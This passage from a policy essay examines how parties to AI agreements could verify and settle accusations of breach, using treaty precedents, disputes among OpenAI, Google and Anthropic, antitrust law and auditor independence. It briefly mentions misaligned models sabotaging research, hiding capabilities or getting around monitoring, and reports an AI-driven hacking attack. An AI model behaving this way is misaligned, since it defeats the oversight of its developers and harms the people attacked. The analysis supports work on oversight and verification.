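Russia did not deny that it had turned inspectors away, so nobody had to weigh evidence about this breach. The two governments disagreed only about whether Russia had a good excuse. Better monitoring could not have saved the treaty from a quarrel about Ukraine, and the INF Treaty might also have collapsed even if Russia had tested its missile openly.

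The refusal also left both sides without inspectors to confirm each other's warhead numbers, so an odd satellite picture would have been harder to explain. An AI agreement should therefore treat a refusal of monitoring as a breach in itself, with its own response. A can prove the refusal without showing that B trained anything.

### Closing a case and correcting the record

Some accusations, such as the yellow-rain charge and Cuba's complaint about the insects, never reach a formal end. An innocent B would want a rule that closes its case.

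The closing record could state the question, the evidence both sides accept, and one of three findings: a breach, no breach shown, or unresolved. An unresolved case should expire after, say, a year without new evidence. A could then no longer cite it to justify a response, although its analysts would remember it. New evidence would reopen the case.

A finding of no breach should end A's countermeasures on a fixed date, without another vote, and A should hand over whatever it withheld. A should also correct the accusation with everyone who heard it. If its foreign minister accused B on television, a note on a ministry website isn't enough. If A raised the matter only in the commission, A should correct it only there, since a public statement would publicize a suspicion that few had heard of. Allies who received A's intelligence need the correction too, or they will go on treating B as a suspect.

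The correction should also explain what misled A, as far as possible without revealing B's secrets, so that other parties can avoid the same mistake. Closed cases are the best available evidence of how often a monitoring instrument errs in practice.

### Who pays, and how to deter abuse

An inspection takes up B's staff time and may lose it customers or expose its secrets. Requiring A to pay whenever the inspectors find nothing would deter honest accusers. Suppose that a fruitless inspection causes A embarrassment and ill will worth 1 point. A should then request an inspection when the probability of a breach exceeds 1/41, or 2.4 per cent. If A also faced a 10-point penalty for each fruitless inspection, the threshold would rise to 11/51, or 22 per cent. A government that put the probability of a breach at 16 per cent would then not request an inspection, even though one would be worthwhile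 for both parties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention penalises accusers for abuse, not for error. After a challenge inspection, its Executive Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should bear any of the costs. The clause is untested, and it is weak because the council may decide to charge nothing and a large state can easily afford an inspection. The test-ban treaty allows stronger penalties when its council rejects or halts an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive. The council can make the accuser pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections and bar it from the council for a time.

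To judge whether a request was abusive, reviewers need to know what the accuser believed when making it. As with an attack, A could file its evidence under seal beforehand. The reviewers would open the file only if the inspection found nothing, and would ask whether the evidence could have made a reasonable government suspicious. If A had acted honestly, a common fund would cover B's costs. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty similarly protects whistleblowers who report violations in good faith and makes retaliation against them a violation.

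A quota on inspection requests avoids the need to judge the motive behind each one. Each party could have, for example, four requests a year and get one back whenever the inspectors found a breach. Tactical requests would then leave A with fewer chances to pursue real suspicions. However, B could run harmless work that looks suspicious at several sites until A had used up its quota. A should therefore also get a request back when B could easily have explained the signal beforehand and did not.

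Either side may use an accusation to gather intelligence. Moscow claimed that Washington had made up the missile charge to learn about Russian technology, according to The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018). American intelligence thought that Moscow kept asking for evidence to find out how the United States had detected the tests. Neutral inspectors who report only whether the site complied would make both tactics less useful.

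The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues deals most directly with the worst mistake, an attack on an innocent party. Any party can file a complaint about the misuse of "protective actions". If the Executive Council finds on review that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can impose the same measures as for any other violation, and can also recommend protective actions against the attacker.

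The draft does not list compensation among these measures. Chips for a site of 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million at the draft's 2025 prices, before counting the building and lost business. The conditions for ending an attack also suit a guilty party better than an innocent one. The attacker must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, once the other side has verifiably given up its chips, or once the attacker decides that the threat is over. An innocent B has no forbidden activity to cease, so its quickest way out may be to surrender chips it was entitled to keep. The treaty could add a finding that the activity never took place, which would end the attack and oblige the attacker to pay compensation.

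### The invented case ends twice

On day 14 of the timetable, the commissioners record A's question as unresolved. B has refused to let A check its meters, and A's analyst puts the chance of a hidden run at 16 per cent. That probability justifies extra monitoring but not suspension. A uses its right under the agreement to install a meter in each hall to see whether thousands of chips pause at the same moment.

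Suppose first that B is guilty. It is secretly training a model with 10^26 FLOP, which takes the site 116 days, and is about halfway through. Within two weeks the meters record the simultaneous pauses, and the analyst's estimate rises to 81 per cent. Going by the table alone, A could now withdraw or even use force. But an inspection can settle the matter before the run ends, which is still weeks away, so A stops declaring its own runs and sends inspectors. They find the training files, and B admits the run.

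B files the declaration it owed, pays for the inspection and accepts the hall meters for two years. Once the technicians have checked the declaration, A files its own missing declarations. B keeps the model, because the agreement only required it to declare the run, but A now has the information B should have declared at the start. A also adds more of B's sites to the routine inspection list. If B had refused the inspectors, A would have suspended the whole agreement and set a date for giving notice of withdrawal.

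Suppose that B is innocent. The meters show jobs that start and stop separately through the night, and after two weeks without simultaneous pauses the estimate falls to about 4 per cent. This is below the threshold for extra monitoring, so A removes the meters. B explains that it had refused access because the readings would have revealed a military customer's working hours. The two sides agree that in future they will use a sealed meter that reports only whether the training pattern is present.

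The commissioners record that no breach was shown and that overnight jobs in those halls caused the alarm. The common fund pays for B's engineers' time. A owes no penalty, because the alarm was about eight times as likely if B was hiding a run as if it was complying, and B had refused a simple check. A had told two allies about its suspicion, so it writes to both to withdraw it.

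## Disputed accusations among AI companies

If A and B are companies, A still has to decide how far to trust an alarm, whom to ask and when to act. But A and B have no commission where their officials can talk in private, and neither can demand to inspect the other. A's evidence may come from B's published safety documents or from traces that B's staff leave on A's systems. If A takes its suspicion to a journalist, B may first learn of it from the news.

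A and B also cannot safely agree in advance on how to punish each other, as two states might, because a competition authority could treat the agreement as cartel enforcement.

### OpenAI's safety plan and GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and not mislead anyone about whether they do. Each company decides what its framework promises.

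In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under its framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards the framework requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards protect against a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

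The dispute is over how to read one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model at the High cyber level, the safeguards column requires strong protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The next column, which describes the risk, mentions models that could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction. OpenAI argues that the safeguards address that risk and therefore apply only to a model with both abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promises a clearer version.

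Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that it did not look ambiguous to him. The plain reading favours the accusers, because the table of required safeguards does not mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some support from another table in the framework, which requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is also at the High level in any tracked area. This suggests that the combination matters. But OpenAI would need that rule for biological capabilities on either reading, so the rule is weak evidence for OpenAI's reading.

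According to the accusers, almost no factual dispute remains. The system card acknowledges that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use was not immediate enough for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

On OpenAI's reading, the question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgment that the model had not shown this ability, but admitted that it had no robust test for it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. The system card also reports that American government testers saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks for tens of hours. That falls short of the framework's definition, which involves carrying out a serious attack without human direction, but it is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion.

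OpenAI also applied two standards of proof in the same document. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because the company could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because the company had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had used the first standard for both, the safeguards would probably have been required under either reading.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which are at most $1 million per violation. That is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers, so publicity probably deters companies more than the fine does. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a decision on the claim since. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in July, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices,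 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Later models carried out that attack, so a judgment on it would not necessarily settle what the table meant in February.

Courts often read an ambiguous clause in a contract against the party that drafted it. The rule would suit safety frameworks, because the company alone chooses the words and can correct them at any time. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he said that the law only requires companies to adopt a plan, be honest about it and change it when needed. However, if courts read every ambiguous phrase strictly, companies will write shorter plans with fewer promises. A milder rule would apply the stricter reading only from the day somebody points out the ambiguity until the company corrects the text.

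### Google's late safety report

Google's critics relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are not legally binding. Google and other developers signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to be open about their safety work, except where disclosure would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Under Paragraph VIII, they also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models.

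Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. It called the release experimental. A short card followed 22 days later, and a fuller report on 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had also promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and to the G7 countries in 2024.

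In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the release of Gemini 2.5 a "breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The campaign group PauseAI (2025) organised the letter, which cites paragraph VIII. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model. Google said that the institute had received the model only after its release.

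Nobody disputes that the report was late, but the Seoul text sets no deadline. Outsiders also cannot tell how much testing Google did before the release, or who did it. Google could easily clear this up by publishing a list of testers, with the date each received the model and the risks each examined. The dates seem unlikely to reveal trade secrets.

The Seoul commitments created no body that could rule on the complaint, so the accusation and denial remain unresolved. Some commentators objected that Meta and xAI disclosed far less about their models than Google DeepMind, whose London headquarters made it a natural target for British politicians. Public accusations tend to fall on companies that the accusers can embarrass, so the number of accusations is a poor estimate of how common violations are.

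### Who was behind 24,000 accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The disputes are about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

In January 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that web pages in its training data contained many of them. This is plausible, and it weakens a common kind of evidence of distillation, since a model that introduces itself as ChatGPT may have picked up the phrase from the web.

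In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, which therefore accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total.

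The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might produce in a few weeks. One account would hardly stand out, so the evidence has to come from comparing many accounts, just as an analyst would have to compare B's sites to find a training run split among them. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and shared infrastructure, and in some cases from what other companies had seen.

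But the accusation combines several claims, and the evidence for them is not equally good:

- **One operator ran many of the accounts.** Accounts that act in step are good evidence of this. However, resellers also sell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, so some of the traffic may have come from unrelated customers.
- **The operator worked for the named company.** This depends on records that only Anthropic and its partners hold.
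- **The company trained a model on the answers.** Only the accused has the training data. Developers also question rival models to compare them with their own, and 150,000 exchanges is not an implausible number for that.

Fortune (2026) noted that such copying is hard to distinguish from standard industry practice. Anthropic also had reasons to make the accusation public, since it competes with these companies and favours American controls on chip exports to China. These motives do not make its evidence wrong, but outsiders cannot check it, and neither a court nor a neutral investigator appears to have done so. Anthropic can close accounts and improve its detection without anyone's agreement.

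| Accusation | Text relied on | Reply | Main source of doubt | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI skipped safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Its own framework, binding under SB 53 | The safeguards apply only with long-range autonomy | Unclear wording | A ruling on the text |
| Google hid who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seoul commitments, paragraph VIII | It met its commitments, and outsiders tested the model | Missing evidence | Names of testers and dates |
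| Chinese developers copied American models | Terms of service | DeepSeek denied deliberate copying of OpenAI's answers | Contested attribution | Account records and the accused companies' training data |

### The sugar refiners' weekly meetings

The Sugar Institute, formed at the end of 1927 by refiners with nearly all of the United States' cane-sugar capacity, left the best record of how rivals handled such accusations among themselves. It enforced a code of ethics that required refiners to do business in the same open way, so that secret discounts would be easier to notice. It never fixed prices, quotas or market shares, according to Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*.

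Genesove and Mullin also studied detailed notes of the institute's weekly meetings in *Rules, communication, and collusion* (2001). The refiners used the meetings to interpret the code, adapt it to unforeseen cases and work out whether somebody had cheated. They also explained their own unusual actions so that the others would not mistake them for cheating. Some did cheat, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent. Genesove and Mullin attribute this partly to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents.

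This is almost the reverse of Green and Porter's model of the railway cartel, in which firms punish one another even though none has cheated. The refiners could investigate first because they met every week and because one secret discount took only a few sales from the others. A and B could copy the refiners' habit of explaining unusual conduct beforehand, for example by announcing that a model is an early test version and saying when its safety report will appear. They would be less able to wait for an investigation if one of them might gain a lasting lead in the meantime.

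The refiners also had to rely largely on each other's word. As Genesove and Mullin point out, a company's head office can audit its own divisions much more thoroughly than a trade association can audit its members. An association of AI companies without its own auditors would have the same weakness.

### What competition law lets rivals discuss

The American government sued the Sugar Institute in 1931, and the Supreme Court ruled against the Institute in 1936. The Court objected to the "steps taken to secure adherence, without deviation" to the prices and terms that sugar refiners had announced. Refiners could still publish their terms, but they could not police one another's compliance.

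Cooper and Kuhn, economists who study collusion, write that American and European bans on price-fixing are in effect bans on certain conversations. Most lawyers consider it legal for companies to arrive at the same high price without talking. By analogy, an AI company may read a competitor's safety framework and decide to match it. But if executives from the two companies meet and agree that neither will train a model above a threshold, the companies have agreed to limit what they produce.

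A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for agreeing to hold back competition over pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. An agreement between AI companies to slow down could raise the same complaint, since it would also delay products that customers want. Courts are more lenient towards shared safety standards and exchanges of information about hazards, and they usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition.

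Antitrust rules on exchanging information are also poorly suited to a dispute between two companies. Until 2023, American guidance written for hospitals, and widely borrowed elsewhere, treated an exchange of price and cost data as safe if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of the data behind any statistic. A's claim that B broke its promise could not meet these conditions, because it involves only two companies and is not a statistic. A complaints procedure therefore has to be justified on the different ground that its findings contain no prices, dates or product plans.

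Companies can also use safety rules against competitors. In August 2026 OpenAI called for California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the extension might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. Companies can file complaints under such a law for the same purpose, so whoever receives the complaints has to judge them on the evidence and not on who sent them.

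### Where a complaint can go in 2026

The White House accord calls for outside auditors and for a committee of each company's board to oversee internal controls. Auditors ordinarily report to the client that hires them, and the client decides what to do about their findings. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the text describes the accord as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles". Because the accord is voluntary, an outsider with a complaint can only write to the company, the administration or a newspaper.

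In the same month, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators on site can notice a problem without waiting for a complaint, and they could answer an outsider's question within days. But the company grants the access and can presumably narrow or withdraw it. As in the METR inquiry, the findings would depend heavily on the terms of access.

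SB 53 comes closest to a real complaints procedure. When the California Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its subpoena of OpenAI at the end of September, it invited anyone with information about such incidents to report it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Unlike rivals and watchdogs, state investigators can compel a company to hand over documents. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena does not mean the company has broken any rule.

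| Arrangement | Who may complain | Who sees the evidence | Who decides | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Anyone, informally | The company's auditor | The company | Whatever the company chooses, and bad publicity |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators themselves | The evaluators, within the access granted | The company | A critical report, if the terms allow one |
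| SB 53 | Anyone can report, but only the attorney general can sue | State investigators, then a court | A court | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Oversight ordered by a court | A state attorney general | An overseer under the court's order | A judge | Penalties for defying the court |

SB 53, as passed in 2025, does not require an outside audit. It only requires developers to state how far outsiders took part in testing. The original version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits. If a state approves several such bodies, developers will be tempted to choose the most lenient. A court order avoids that problem, but a state has to go to court to get one, and by then the accusation is public. According to Tom's Hardware, Florida's attorney general asked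 a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without third-party oversight.

None of these arrangements gives A a private way to ask whether B has kept its commitments. A can report B to a state, but the state need not tell A anything, as the Midas Project discovered.

### A neutral auditor who reports only a finding

A workable procedure could start from the safety frameworks the companies have already published. Each company would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, promising only to follow its own framework and to give the auditor access to the records that show whether it does. The companies would make no promises to each other about what they train or when.

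| Day | Step | What A learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sends the auditor a complaint that names the clause and includes its evidence | Nothing |
| 3 | The auditor rejects the complaint, or tells B which clause is in question and orders it to preserve its records | Whether the auditor accepted the complaint |
| 10 | B answers, and the auditor's staff begin to examine the records at B's offices | Nothing |
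| 40 | B sees a draft, corrects errors of fact and marks its secrets | Nothing |
| 60 | The auditor publishes one of four findings: breach, no breach shown, unclear text or unresolved | The finding |

Watchdog groups and employees could complain in the same way. The auditor would not tell B who had complained, although B might guess. Thirty days is realistic for the examination, since METR published its report four weeks after settling the terms with OpenAI. If the breach also violates the law, the auditor would send its file to the attorney general, who would decide whether to sue.

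In the OpenAI dispute, an auditor would probably have reported that the text was unclear. OpenAI would then have had to correct the wording by a fixed date and follow the stricter reading until it did. In the Google dispute, the auditor could have checked the testers and the dates and published only whether they matched the promise. The distillation dispute is harder to resolve. The auditor could confirm, without publishing Anthropic's records, that they were genuine and pointed to a particular company. But it could not examine the accused companies' training data unless they had signed too, so whether they had trained on the answers would stay unresolved.

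### Trade secrets

A can learn little from the findings themselves. If A may make four complaints a year and each has four possible findings, the findings can distinguish at most 256 possibilities. But A could still learn something valuable from a well-chosen complaint. Suppose B's framework requires certain safeguards for any model at the High cyber level. If the auditor wrote that no breach had occurred because B had no such model, A would know how far B's research had got. The auditor should therefore give the same finding whether B has the safeguards or does not yet need them.

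The auditor's staff would learn much more about B than A would, and some of them would later want jobs at A. The companies could require a waiting period before such a move, keep the records on B's premises, and let the staff take away only their notes, once an official whom both companies accept has checked them. The check adds a few days but removes B's best excuse for refusing access.

### Antitrust

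Because the auditor publishes each finding, customers learn of it when rivals do. The sugar refiners, by contrast, withheld some of their statistics from buyers, and the courts ordered them to stop. The auditor also would not share information about prices or release dates, and A would decide alone how to respond.

The procedure is most exposed to antitrust claims when one company's restraint depends on another's, which is also when it would be most useful. Suppose A's framework says that A will hold back a dangerous model as long as B does the same. A finding that B is holding back then keeps A's restraint in place, and a lawyer could describe the auditor as the hub through which two competitors agree to limit output. Anthropic's current policy already ties a pause partly to its position relative to competitors. The companies are on safer ground if the findings only show whether public statements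 are true, but the procedure begins to resemble the meetings of the Sugar Institute if a joint slowdown depends on those findings.

SB 53 may be a partial answer because it requires a company by law to keep to its framework, whereas the refiners in the 1936 judgment held each other to their terms. For a joint slowdown, the companies would need more protection. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Such a letter does not bind foreign authorities or prevent private lawsuits, so a statute exempting the procedure from antitrust law would be more secure.

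### Auditor capture

An auditor whom B hires and pays has a reason to keep B happy. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but economists led by Esther Duflo found through independent checks that 59 per cent did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. The auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

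A and B could copy all of this, but independent auditors would be harder to find. Gujarat had many qualified auditors, and the engineers could go back to the same chimney and measure again. Few organisations can judge the safety work of a leading AI company, and those that can depend on access to the companies' next models. METR acknowledged some of this pressure in its inquiry at OpenAI. Choosing by lottery among two or three such organisations would not remove that dependence. Long contracts that the companies cannot cancel would reduce it, and so would a fund large enough to let the auditors turn down favours such as free use of the models.

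Repeat checks are still possible, but B must keep the records of each case for several years after the finding, in a form that a second team can read without B's help. If that team re-examined one closed case in five, chosen at random, an auditor who had covered up a single breach would have a 20 per cent chance of having that case rechecked. An auditor who had covered up three would have a 49 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked.
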